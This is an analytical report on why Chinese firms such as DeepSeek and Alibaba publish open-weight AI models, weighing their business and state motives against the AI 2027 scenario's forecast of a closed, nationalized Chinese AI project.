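# China's open-weight AI models and the closed national project imagined in AI 2027

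## The Chinese project in AI 2027 and the first objection to it

Since January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model called R1, Chinese firms have regularly published capable AI models that anyone can download, run and alter. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models on their own computers and sell access to them. The Chinese releases continued, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China crack down on open weight models*, even though many observers expected Beijing to stop them. This openness is also hard to reconcile with *AI 2027*, probably the best-known forecast of the period, in which China merges its AI companies into one secretive national project in the middle of 2026.

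*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, tells that story period by period, from mid-2025 to the arrival of AI far beyond human ability. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. They worked forward from the present by asking what would happen next, threw the draft away many times, and finished with two endings, a race that goes badly and a slowdown in which the American project pauses to make its AI safe. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a site on law and national security, Kokotajlo described the scenario as a best guess, at each point, about what was most likely to happen next. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), of the podcast 80,000 Hours, report that millions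 of people have read it, including the American vice-president, J. D. Vance.

### Weights, and who gets to have them

The AI models discussed here are very long lists of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, then adjusts them further until it follows instructions and solves problems. Engineers measure training compute, the amount of computation this takes, in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. AI 2027 puts GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the leading American model in its scenario for late 2025 at 10^27, fifty times as much. The finished weights are a file, perhaps several terabytes long, that costs almost nothing to copy. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model and also train it further, for purposes its maker never intended.

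The maker of a closed model keeps that file private. Customers send requests and get answers back, often through an API, which lets their own software use a model running on the maker's machines. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude work this way. The maker of an open-weight model puts the weights up for download. People loosely call such models "open source", but Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* reserves that term for the most open end of a spectrum, where developers also disclose the training data and training code. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) draws the same line. The forecasters and officials discussed in this report usually say "open source" where "open-weight" would be more accurate.

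The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time. The capability lag is the number of months before some open-weight model matches what a frontier model could do.

Open release seems like a bad way to run a company. The Takshashila Institution estimates that training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs around $200 million, and most American firms recover such sums by charging for use. A firm that publishes its weights can still sell access to its own copy, but it can't charge much more than anyone else who hosts the same model. What we should expect China to do next depends on why its firms release their weights anyway.

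### How DeepCent becomes a national project

The leading American company in the scenario is OpenBrain, and the leading Chinese one is DeepCent. Both are fictional, to avoid singling out a real firm. A footnote names DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba among the Chinese companies with strong projects.

By late 2025 OpenBrain has trained Agent-1, a model whose main strength is AI research. In early 2026 the company is making algorithmic progress (finding methods that get more out of the same computers) 50% faster than it would without AI help. Around the same time several publicly available models catch up with Agent-0, OpenBrain's previous public model, and AI 2027 mentions that one of them has open weights. It doesn't identify the model's maker, and open release plays no further part in the story before the theft.

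The mid-2026 section of AI 2027 is headed "China Wakes Up". American export controls have kept the best chips out of China, and the Chinese state has given the country's AI firms little support. China holds about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, equivalent to three million Nvidia H100 chips, by smuggling chips, buying older ones and making its own, which are about three years behind. DeepCent does impressive work with what it has, and its models are about six months behind OpenBrain's best. AI 2027 explains the six months in a footnote. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 about a month after o1 came out, but OpenAI had presumably had something comparable in-house for some months before that, so the real gap was wider than the release dates suggested.

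In AI 2027, China's General Secretary makes the decision himself. He prefers factories to software and has been suspicious of software companies, but hawks in the Party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most of what people can. He gives in and sets in motion "the nationalization of Chinese AI research". AI 2027 gives no other reason for the decision, though it has just explained that the shortage of compute limits what DeepCent can achieve without government support.

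AI 2027 describes a gradual collaboration, with much of the detail in footnotes. At first the companies share only ideas, because each is busy finishing work it has begun. By the end of 2026 they are sharing model weights and dividing tasks among their data centres. One campus might run the main training while another produces synthetic data and a third runs experiments. Over a year, the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent. The state creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant new data centre and secure offices and housing, where the researchers will eventually move. The collective already uses almost half of China's AI compute, and over 80% of new chips go to the zone.

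None of this closes the gap, because OpenBrain's stronger models speed up its research more than China's weaker ones do, and China falls behind on algorithms. Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights, assuming they'll get only one chance before security tightens. The leadership could take Agent-1 now but decides to wait for a better model. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which can triple the pace of its algorithmic progress, and withholds it from the public. In February Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights on the leadership's orders. The Americans notice an unusual data transfer too late to stop it, and the President authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent. These do little damage because the zone by then holds 40% of China's AI compute and the Chinese have cut it off from outside networks.

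In these chapters, AI 2027 never says that DeepCent stops publishing its models. Readers can reasonably infer this from the guarded campus and the severed connections, since a state that isolates its researchers is unlikely to post their results online every few months. But this means that nobody in the story decides on one of its larger changes, China's shift from a country whose best-known laboratory gives its models away to one that hides them.

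In reality, the Chinese firm Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes it as the first Chinese model to lead a widely watched coding leaderboard. The day after the release, General Secretary Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "encourage open-source". In the same speech he called for laws, monitoring and emergency-response systems to keep AI secure.

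### The question the scenario skips

In the spring of 2025, a writer who posts as 1a3orn on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, complained that the scenario's Xi has hardly any motive for what he does. One of the two problems the writer saw was with nationalization. If the state nationalizes because Chinese firms lag in algorithms, the writer argued, the gap is too small to explain the decision. The gap between a well-run laboratory and a badly run one can be several times larger, and officials couldn't see the smaller gap anyway.

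1a3orn also could find no discussion in the story or its supplements of why China was releasing models openly, and argued that a forecaster who can't explain what a government is doing now is poorly placed to predict what it will do later. That seems right as a point about method. A trend may well reverse, but predicting when requires some idea of what sustains it.

1a3orn then suggested three things China might gain. The first is damage to Western investment. If a cheap or free model is nearly as good as the best American one, customers will pay less for the American model, American companies can expect lower profits, and investors will fund fewer data centres. Lower profits hurt China less because it builds infrastructure whether or not any particular company stands to profit. The early steps of this argument are easy to see by 2026. Webster describes the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic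 as facing cheaper rivals from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot that customers can host and customize themselves. The last step, from lower prices to fewer American data centres, is much more speculative. The argument also requires the free models to be close to the frontier, since customers are unlikely to give up a much better product for one that is two years old.

The second possible gain comes from China's industry. If national power depends on AI and factories together, and not on AI alone, then spreading AI evenly over the world most helps the country with the most factories, which is China. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, makes a related case at greater length. It argues that China's open approach reinforces its industrial dominance, and that wide adoption leads to improvements that bring wider adoption.

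This is where the disagreement with the scenario runs deepest, I suspect deeper than either side said at the time.

In AI 2027, the decisive advantage comes from software improving software inside a data centre, while the factories outside stay much the same. If that is how things go, giving away near-frontier models means giving away that advantage, and a Chinese leader who understood this would stop releasing them. If AI pays off mainly through ports, power grids and assembly lines, he has much less reason to stop. So a forecast that China will close its models depends partly on a forecast of how fast AI will improve itself, and also on whether Chinese leaders believe that second forecast.

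The third gain is diplomatic. American officials and executives have defended export controls as a way to keep the technology's benefits and powers in American hands, and open release lets China present itself as the generous country. Of the three gains, this one fits Xi's public words best. Webster quotes him calling for "cooperation and sharing" alongside openness in the July 2026 speech. But those words are weak evidence of motive, because a government pursuing either of the other two aims would talk the same way.

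All three advantages go to the Chinese state, but it was firms that released the models. Another commenter in the thread suggested that the firms wanted to show investors they had built their own models. An investor can't tell whether a little-known laboratory with only a chat website is reselling someone else's model, the commenter argued, but a laboratory that publishes its weights and explains its training has shown that the work is its own. Nathan Lambert, who follows the Chinese laboratories closely, gave a similarly practical account in *Kimi K3*, a July 2026 piece in his newsletter, Interconnects. He wrote that the firms needed adoption, attention and feedback, particularly from the San Francisco Bay Area, and released their models openly to get them. He added that for a long time there was very little Chinese policy on the subject. If he is right, 1a3orn's list explains why Beijing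 might tolerate or encourage open release better than it explains how the practice began.

### Kokotajlo's answer

Kokotajlo replied to the criticism in the thread. He said he had a light version of nationalization in mind, mainly to let the companies use one another's models and algorithmic secrets. He conceded that China might keep releasing models openly forever, "at least while they remain behind the frontier", but he thought its incentives would change if it believed it was winning.

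By Kokotajlo's own condition, the Chinese firms in the story should have been publishing throughout the period in which they join the closed national project, because DeepCent is six months behind in mid-2026 and still behind when China steals Agent-2. His description of light nationalization raises another difficulty. Firms that publish their weights and methods already let one another use them, so a merger would add only pooled computers and secrecy from the Americans. Pooling computers would help a country short of chips, but secrecy is worth less to the side that is behind, because the leader has less need to copy its methods.

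One can defend the scenario with arguments other than the one it gives, which is about the race towards AGI. Another participant in the thread listed reasons for China to close its models that have nothing to do with being ahead: fear of social upheaval inside China, fear of terrorists with biological or chemical weapons, and a general wish for more state control. A government planning to steal a rival's best model would also have reason to keep its work secret, since publishing anything built on the stolen weights would give everyone access to them.

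### Closure through fear of hacking

Alexander had already described another route in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, where he speaks for himself and not for the team. He expects hacking to be the first AI skill that frightens governments, because models are improving quickly at code, hackers need no laboratory or explosives, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. Once AI is good at hacking, he thinks governments will step in and restrict open-source models unless somebody finds a way to guarantee that users can't train them to hack. Such a guarantee is hard to give because anyone can retrain an open model. He expects pressure on companies like Meta and DeepSeek to hold back releases in the meantime.

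Alexander's mechanism doesn't depend on who is winning. A government might restrict a model that is six months behind the frontier if the model is good enough to attack the country's own hospitals and banks, so Chinese AI could close under the same conditions in which Kokotajlo expected it to stay open. The mechanism doesn't require a merger either, because Beijing could leave a dozen competing firms in place and forbid them to publish models above some level of ability. In the speech in which he praised open source, Xi also called for monitoring and emergency systems, which is at least compatible with such a ban.

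Alexander also explains why open models matter so little in the story. The leading companies are a year or two ahead of the best open models, he writes, and the burst of self-improvement that produces superhuman AI takes only a year or two, so when the leaders' models overtake people, the open ones have only edged past the best models that existed in 2025. The first of these figures is hard to square with the scenario itself. DeepCent is six months behind. Had it kept publishing its best work, as DeepSeek did with R1, the open models would have been about six months behind too. So the year or two holds only if the Chinese leaders stop publishing, or if one measures from models that American companies keep in-house. By July 2026 the Interconnects estimate was that the gap, whether one compares open models with closed or Chinese with American, had shrunk from a much-debated six to nine months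 to perhaps three to five. (In a post on LessWrong, another writer pressed the more general complaint, calling it "untenable" that scenarios such as AI 2027 leave open-source AI out.)

### What the authors have written since

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project assessed its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. It also found that the top American companies were closer together than in the scenario, with a lead of zero to two months. The assessment covered only the chapters set in 2025, so it did not include the nationalization.

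The slower pace does affect how much to make of July 2026, though. AI 2027 puts the General Secretary's change of heart in mid-2026, about fifteen months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those fifteen months take about twenty-three, which would move his change of heart to around the beginning of spring 2027. He responds to the growing power of AI, not to the date, so a defender can say that his moment hasn't come yet. Kokotajlo's own forecast had moved earlier again by the summer. In February his median date for AI that fully automates coding was 2029, and by late July he expected all AI research to be automated by the end of 2028. This defense may therefore hold for some months, but not for years.

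In the summer interviews he still treated China as a follower. He told Lawfare that the American lead was about six months, the same figure the scenario gives DeepCent. Rodriguez and Cox report his view that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China as well. By the condition he set in 2025, a China in that position has every reason to keep publishing.

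His new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation, not a forecast, and it involves far more openness than any Chinese firm has offered. The United States and China would agree to carry out all new AI research in data centres open to inspectors from both sides, and to publish how each model is trained, partly so that other companies and countries can catch up. Without such a deal, he told Lawfare, power will concentrate in the United States, and a few Chinese followers are "cold comfort" to a country like India. That remark doesn't take into account the models that an Indian company can already download and run on its own machines.

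## DeepSeek: a hedge fund's laboratory that published its best models

The best-known of these downloadable models come from DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou that the hedge fund High-Flyer set up and paid for. High-Flyer trades by computer program, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied AI at Zhejiang University. By 2023 the fund had 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, more than any other Chinese company outside the technology giants. Liang told 暗涌Waves in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that large language models had no direct connection with finance, so he had created a separate company to build them.

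DeepSeek first drew wide attention in May 2024 with V2. Running it cost one yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about a seventieth of the cost of running OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of an interview Liang gave that July. V2 was cheaper partly because it used less memory. As a language model generates text, it stores data about all the text so far, which fills up the chips' memory. V2 compresses this data to between 5% and 13% of its usual size. DeepSeek published the method, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their prices.

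V3 followed in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek released R1's weights, code and a technical report, but not its training data, according to ChinaTalk's early 2025 essay *DeepSeek*. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model without paying. DeepSeek has released all its models since R1 on the same terms, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, written in the summer of 2026. V3.1 and V3.2 came out later in 2025. V4 came out in late April 2026, and V4.1 has followed. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, describes V4 as the firm's first model with a trillion parameters (weights).

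### Liang's reasons

In the July 2024 interview, Liang was asked how he could protect an innovation he was giving away. He answered that closed source gives only a temporary lead, since OpenAI's secrecy hadn't stopped others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's real advantage was its staff, who learn by inventing things and can then invent more. The company lost nothing by publishing, he said, and engineers enjoy seeing other people build on their work. He described openness as more cultural than commercial.

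Liang explained recruitment in a similar way. Nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas, he said, and most of the staff were recent graduates or doctoral students from top universities. He believed that China's best researchers went unrecognized because so few Chinese firms attempted hard research, and that DeepSeek attracted them by attempting it. Open release presumably helps, because researchers can point to their published work, which employees of a closed laboratory can't do.

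The effect of openness on recruitment is hard to separate from that of pay, though. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's salaries were comparable to ByteDance's. *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (刘, 2026) reports that by 2026 Liang was telling investors that keeping the team together was the one interest he could not give up, and that the danger of losing staff had eased now that they had share options. Openness may have attracted people, but he seems to have relied on equity to keep them.

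The argument about secrets also has a gap. If rivals need six months to work out a method, hiding it gains six months. Liang himself has said that a few months can completely change the outcome, and he ranks time second only to cost among the factors that decide competition between frontier models, according to 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), a Chinese news summary of his remarks. A follower can hold both views, because the leader already knows much of what the follower keeps secret. But the other Chinese laboratories are followers as well, and they compete for DeepSeek's customers.

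Liang gave the fullest statement of his reasons in a nearly four-hour talk to investors in May 2026, a leaked transcript of which spread across the Chinese internet in July. The business site Huxiu, which reprinted it as *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026), warned that speech-recognition software had produced the text, an AI had then tidied it, and DeepSeek had not confirmed it. In one sentence Liang appears to count *not* open-sourcing among the company's sacrifices, which contradicts the surrounding text. However, 李 and 温 (2026) report in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the contents when they checked with it.

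Liang told the investors that the company's vision itself requires openness. He contrasted DeepSeek with Zhipu, the rival known abroad as Z.ai, which he thinks opens its models reluctantly. He also argued on commercial grounds that AI might one day account for a tenth of the economy, and that anyone who tried to keep something that large to themselves would meet too much resistance to succeed. He therefore thinks a firm that limits its own share is more likely to survive and reach AGI.

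Liang gives a more concrete explanation of why free weights don't ruin DeepSeek's own sales. DeepSeek sets its API prices so that a batch of servers pays for itself in ten months. Liang equates this with a sixfold return, which fits servers that last five years. Other companies can download the same model, but he says they can't run it as cheaply, so they would make no money at DeepSeek's price. A firm that wanted a hundredfold return could be undercut even by an outside host whose costs were twenty times DeepSeek's. Figures DeepSeek published in February 2025 are in the same range, with R1's API income averaging $562,027 a day and profits of 545%.

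This arrangement depends on other firms being worse at running DeepSeek's models than DeepSeek is. V4's size probably helps, since few customers own machines that can run it. In 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the transcript, Liang says he worries that others won't manage to get his models running, not that they will use them to compete.

In 2024 DeepSeek's founder said flatly that the company would not go closed. Accounts of his 2026 talk differ on whether he promised to publish its best models. According to the digest, he said the strongest model will be open too, because he can't see what closing it would gain. The news summary adds that DeepSeek won't release a weaker version while keeping a stronger one for itself. The Express Tribune's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, reports only that the top models are "likely"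 to stay open.

### Whether open weights prove who made the model

DeepSeek's timing doesn't fit the suggestion that little-known firms publish weights to show investors the work is their own. In July 2024, High-Flyer was paying for everything, and Liang said he had no plans to raise money in the short term. By the time outside investors arrived in 2026, R1 had already made the company famous. Published weights were also not enough to win over one investor who had joined the negotiations. He told 刘 that his institution admired DeepSeek's abilities but stayed out because the company had disclosed too little about how it would earn money and how backers could eventually sell.

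The explanation fits engineers and users better. An early 2025 ChinaTalk essay quotes Kevin Xu, who writes about Chinese technology, as saying that Chinese programmers know people in the West assume their work is stolen, and want to make something good enough for foreign firms to take. V2 gave DeepSeek's staff some of the satisfaction of doing that. Andrew Carr, formerly of OpenAI, applied the training set-up from the V2 paper to his own models, and the chief analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis thought the paper might be the best of the year.

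Anyone who runs R1 on a machine with no internet connection can be sure it isn't passing the questions to ChatGPT, and a team that follows the technical report and gets similar results knows that the methods work. But nobody outside DeepSeek can check which text went into the training. In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and the open weights were not enough to show whether it had.

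### What the $294,000 paid for

According to the Takshashila Institution, DeepSeek disclosed in *Nature* in September 2025 that training R1 cost $294,000 on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. That comes to $574 per chip, or about twelve days' rent at the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed, which is far too little to cover buying the chips.

Those days of computing covered only the last stage of the work, which turned an existing model, V3, into one that reasons. DeepSeek did this mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek had already trained and released V3 as a separate product, and V3's technical report put the final training run at about $5.6 million. The R1 figure covers only the training added to V3. Anyone starting from nothing would have to pay for both stages, for salaries, and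 for the earlier experiments, which DeepSeek also left out of the V3 figure.

Takshashila puts low cost first among its explanations for Chinese openness and suggests that, if training is really this cheap, a firm might sensibly give its models away without any geopolitical motive. The $294,000 figure is poor support for this, since Takshashila's own estimate for a 2026 frontier model is $200 million, nearly 700 times as high.

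The cost of training also has little direct effect on the decision to publish, because DeepSeek has already spent that money whether or not it releases the weights. By publishing, it gives up income from customers who then run the model themselves or pay another host, but Liang claims that at his prices this loss is close to zero. Low costs help indirectly by letting a company live on modest prices, and for its first three years DeepSeek's costs were small enough for Liang and his hedge fund to cover.

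### Outside money

In the spring of 2026, DeepSeek set out to raise money for the first time. According to the technology news site The Information, Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, had alarmed it. The first round closed in June and raised 51 billion yuan at a valuation of roughly $52 billion. Liang was the biggest contributor, with about 20 billion yuan. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) describes his contribution as a controlling share.

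The transcript leak interrupted the second round. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that the company told would-be investors in July that it was suspending the deal, partly because the online reports had frustrated Liang. Talks resumed, and *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) collected reports from early October of a round of at least $12 billion backed by Tencent. By the end of the month, The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* put the total at nearly $16 billion. Readers can compare the two rounds in 凤凰网's Chinese summary of that report, *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The battery maker CATL is one of the main backers.

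| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | about 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| CATL and its chairman | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| National AI fund | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Share from all state investors | 2% | 27% |

The state money in the second round came largely from companies such as China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, which each invested between 2 and 8 billion yuan. The two telecoms firms also appear in company records from November, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

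Several of these backers have business reasons to favor open weights. Tencent can host DeepSeek's models on its cloud. The chipmakers CXMT and SMIC, which also invested, should gain if more people run Chinese models on Chinese hardware. The venture funds have less to gain from open weights, and the same would be true of public shareholders if DeepSeek goes ahead with the stock-market listing it has been preparing.

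Such shareholders would probably start by asking for higher prices. Liang told the May meeting that demand hardly changes with price in this range, so doubling prices would nearly double revenue. By his rough numbers, DeepSeek charges about six times its costs, while outside hosts' costs are about twenty times DeepSeek's, so it could triple its prices before the hosts became a threat. Investors could therefore get much more profit without asking him to close any models.

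The arrangement looks weaker in what Liang described as the worst case, in which technical progress stops. In a Q&A published in English by The Low Down, he said DeepSeek could then support a listed company by putting everything into selling API access. But rivals would have time to learn to run the same model just as cheaply, and DeepSeek would have a much stronger reason to stop publishing. For now, Liang decides whether to publish. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, thinks the first funding round strengthened Liang's hold on the company, and Fan and Li report that he pledged to investors to keep developing open models.

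### DeepSeek beside DeepCent

A shortage of chips limits both DeepSeek and DeepCent, and both get some of their chips by irregular means. Liang said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, and that DeepSeek needed them less than the big internet companies did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Both companies also trail the Americans. Liang estimated the gap at 12 to 18 months, compared with six months for DeepCent.

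Liang's plans most closely resemble AI 2027 in his expectation that AI will speed up its own development. He told investors that DeepSeek's next model should first of all be useful to DeepSeek, so that the company can build the one after it faster, and he regards this as the quickest way to AGI. Liang says he will keep giving models away, though this expectation might seem a reason to stop. One explanation may be that he expects gradual progress with no critical point, which makes any one release less important. He may also not have thought much about the risks. According to the ChinaTalk article on the leaked minutes, the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting.

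In computing power there is no comparison. Liang put DeepSeek's stock at the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, under 1% of what AI 2027 gives China as a whole in mid-2026. (The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel had guessed at 50,000 back in 2024, which would still be under 2%.)

DeepSeek also has no state project around it. Liang told investors that the government wouldn't give him a cent. ChinaTalk advises against taking this remark literally, given the Party's power over any company. Five months later, state investors supplied more than a quarter of a very large funding round. The Chinese premier's office had already invited him to a policy symposium in January 2025, and DeepSeek's staff now face travel limits. But state money makes up about 19% of the total across the two rounds, less than half of what technology companies put in, and DeepSeek has not absorbed any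 other laboratory's researchers or computers.

Liang does share the worry that makes a merger attractive in the scenario. He told the investors that China has far too many companies building large models, which spreads its resources thin, while three firms have most of America's. He expects the Chinese field to shrink to three or four serious competitors as the others discover how little profit there is in the business.

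## Alibaba's Qwen: free models that sell cloud services, and flagships kept closed

DeepSeek publishes its weights and counts on running them more cheaply than anybody else. Alibaba, the e-commerce company that makes the Qwen models, also owns a large cloud business that rents out computing power, so it can earn money from a free model when others run it on Alibaba's computers.

According to Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026), Tsai, the company's chairman, told a summit in Dubai that firms that only develop models find it hard to make money from open ones, while a company that also owns data centres and applications can make money from those. He said Alibaba was already doing so because people train and run their models on its infrastructure.

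### From a free download to a cloud bill

Zhou Jingren, who runs Alibaba's AI laboratory, described the earlier steps in an April 2025 interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost, which Pandaily published in English as *The Mind Behind Qwen3*. Because the model is free, a company can try it in its business without much hesitation. Alibaba makes this easier by releasing each generation in many sizes. Qwen3, which came out that month, had eight versions, and Zhou recommended 4 billion parameters for phones, 8 billion for PCs and cars, and 32 billion for large-scale use inside companies.

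Some of these users then adapt the model by training it further on their own data or compressing it to fit a smaller machine. Many publish the result, which brings Qwen to people who would never have picked the original. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) describes this as a cycle in which more developers make more versions, which attract more users. Eventually some users need more computing power than they own, which Alibaba can sell them. Alibaba already offers Qwen through its cloud to corporate customers in Southeast Asia and Africa, where many of its rivals have no such reach.

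The cloud sale is the weak step, because developers who use Qwen don't have to rent from Alibaba. They can run it on a laptop for free or pay Amazon to run it on Amazon's machines. Alibaba cites its cloud growth as evidence that the plan works. In the quarter to September 2025, its cloud revenue grew 34% year over year, and the AI-related part at least doubled year over year for the ninth quarter in a row. A general boom in demand for AI computing could also explain this growth, and the figures don't separate customers who came because of a free Qwen model from those who would have come anyway.

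Zhou gave LatePost another reason for openness that has less to do with sales. He thinks open technology at least catches up with closed technology and often overtakes it, as he says happened with Android, so staying closed is the greater risk for a firm. The interviewer had asked him about a saying by Harry Shum, his former colleague at Microsoft, that the leading company always stays closed and the second-place company opens up. Zhou didn't answer this directly and talked about the general benefits of open source.

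### Counting the users

Much of the adapting happens on Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. On 17 March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) reported that developers had built more than 113,000 models on Qwen, more than on Google's and Meta's models combined. Counting every model tagged Qwen brings the total above 200,000. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) had dated the same 113,000 figure to mid-2025. The site's August 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, put the count at 151,448, with 180 to 210 new models each day since January. Counting back at that rate gives between 107,000 and 113,000 at the start of 2026, so the March figure was probably a couple of months old rather than nine.

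CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivative models, about twice the 151,448 on Hugging Face alone. Rai reports that Alibaba also claims more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. These download figures are hard to compare because the Google and Meta numbers come from Hugging Face, while Alibaba supplied its own. Alibaba's 2025 totals also included downloads from ModelScope, a sharing site it runs.

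Both kinds of count also exaggerate use. About half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same small model inflate the download counts of the rest. The figure of 300,000 derivatives is therefore not a count of products, though Qwen's lead over Meta is too large for these problems to explain.

The median download from Hugging Face in 2025 was a model with 406 million parameters, while Alibaba's flagship of August 2026 has 2.4 trillion. Most of Qwen's users therefore probably rely on its small models, so Alibaba could withhold a flagship without losing many users.

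### What scientists chose

Published research offers better evidence of use, because authors normally name the model they used. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of AI models. Many matches were false, since "solar" usually refers to energy and "llama" can mean the animal. Dunivin trained one classifier to check that the name referred to a model, another to check that the authors had used the model rather than only mentioned it, and a third to remove statements disclosing that ChatGPT helped with the writing. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

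Dunivin then separated papers that use several families of models from papers that use only one. A paper comparing models will include whatever is prominent, so its selection is weak evidence of preference, whereas a researcher who uses a single family has had to choose. In the first half of 2026, 44% of the 16,125 single-family papers used an open-weight family. Chinese models made up 61% of those open-weight choices, and Qwen made up 83% of the Chinese share, so Qwen accounted for about half of all open-weight choices and 22% of all single-family papers. OpenAI's GPT models still had 44% of single-family papers, down from 81% in 2023.

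Much of the growth came from China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that among papers that used a single model family in 2026, 37% of those linked to a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9% of those with no visible link to China. The Chinese-linked papers used non-Chinese open models, such as Llama and Mistral, slightly less often than the others did (15% against 18.5%), which suggests that a general preference for openness doesn't explain the gap. Dunivin interprets this as scientists moving to particular suppliers, and I find that hard to dispute.

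The study can't establish why they moved, because Dunivin had no way to separate price from performance, language or ease of access. Papers appear months after the work, so the newest models are missing. The geographical result is less certain than the overall shares, because Dunivin could find an author's country for only 39.5% of the 2026 single-family papers that used Qwen. The study also classifies openness by model family, so a paper that used one of Alibaba's closed models would count as an open-weight choice.

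The largest gap in the data for understanding Alibaba's business is that nobody recorded where the models ran. A chemist who runs Qwen on a university's own computers counts toward the 22% but pays Alibaba nothing.

### The flagships Alibaba kept

Alibaba has never released all its models openly. In January 2025 it began a line of top models called Max, which it offered only through its API and chat app while it published smaller ones. Outsiders lost little at first, because the largest Qwen3 model, which Alibaba released openly that April, beat DeepSeek's R1 on several major tests.

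The policy became more contentious in March 2026, when Lin Junyang, who led the Qwen team, resigned. The chief executive, Eddie Wu, told staff in an e-mail that Alibaba would keep to its open-source strategy, according to eHangzhou's *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM* (2026). But the Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* described internal disagreements over strategy and a shift towards models that the company can charge for. National Technology News' *Alibaba shakes up AI leadership team to refocus on revenue-generating models* says insiders told the newspaper that Lin had caused tension by putting open source and benchmarks ahead of revenue. Zhou, who a year earlier had called staying closed the greater risk, took charge.

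Caixin Global (2026) traces the change to a failure in Alibaba's original plan, which assumed that if people used more AI, the owner of the infrastructure and the open models would profit. Use grew about tenfold in a year, driven by agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing software. But Qwen3.5 was worse at programming than the start-ups' models, so much of the new demand went elsewhere. Alibaba merged five units and set a target of $100 billion a year from cloud and AI within five years, which requires 45% annual growth. In April The Edge Singapore counted three closed models and explained that keeping models closed gives Alibaba more control and lets it charge more users directly, at a time when its e-commerce business was weak.

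| Model | Date | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (largest version, 235 billion parameters) | April 2025 | open |
| Qwen3-Max | 2025 | closed |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.6-Plus | April 2026 | closed; two smaller Qwen3.6 models open |
| Qwen3.7-Max | mid-2026 | closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 August 2026 | open from 13 August, text only |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | closed; smaller Qwen4 models promised |

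*Deccan Chronicle* and others treated the November launch as news because in August Alibaba had, for the first time, published the weights of a Max model, as Lv (2026) reported in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*. Moonshot had made its Kimi K3 available a few weeks before that August release. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that Moonshot and Z.ai had been trading the lead among open models while Alibaba held back its best ones.

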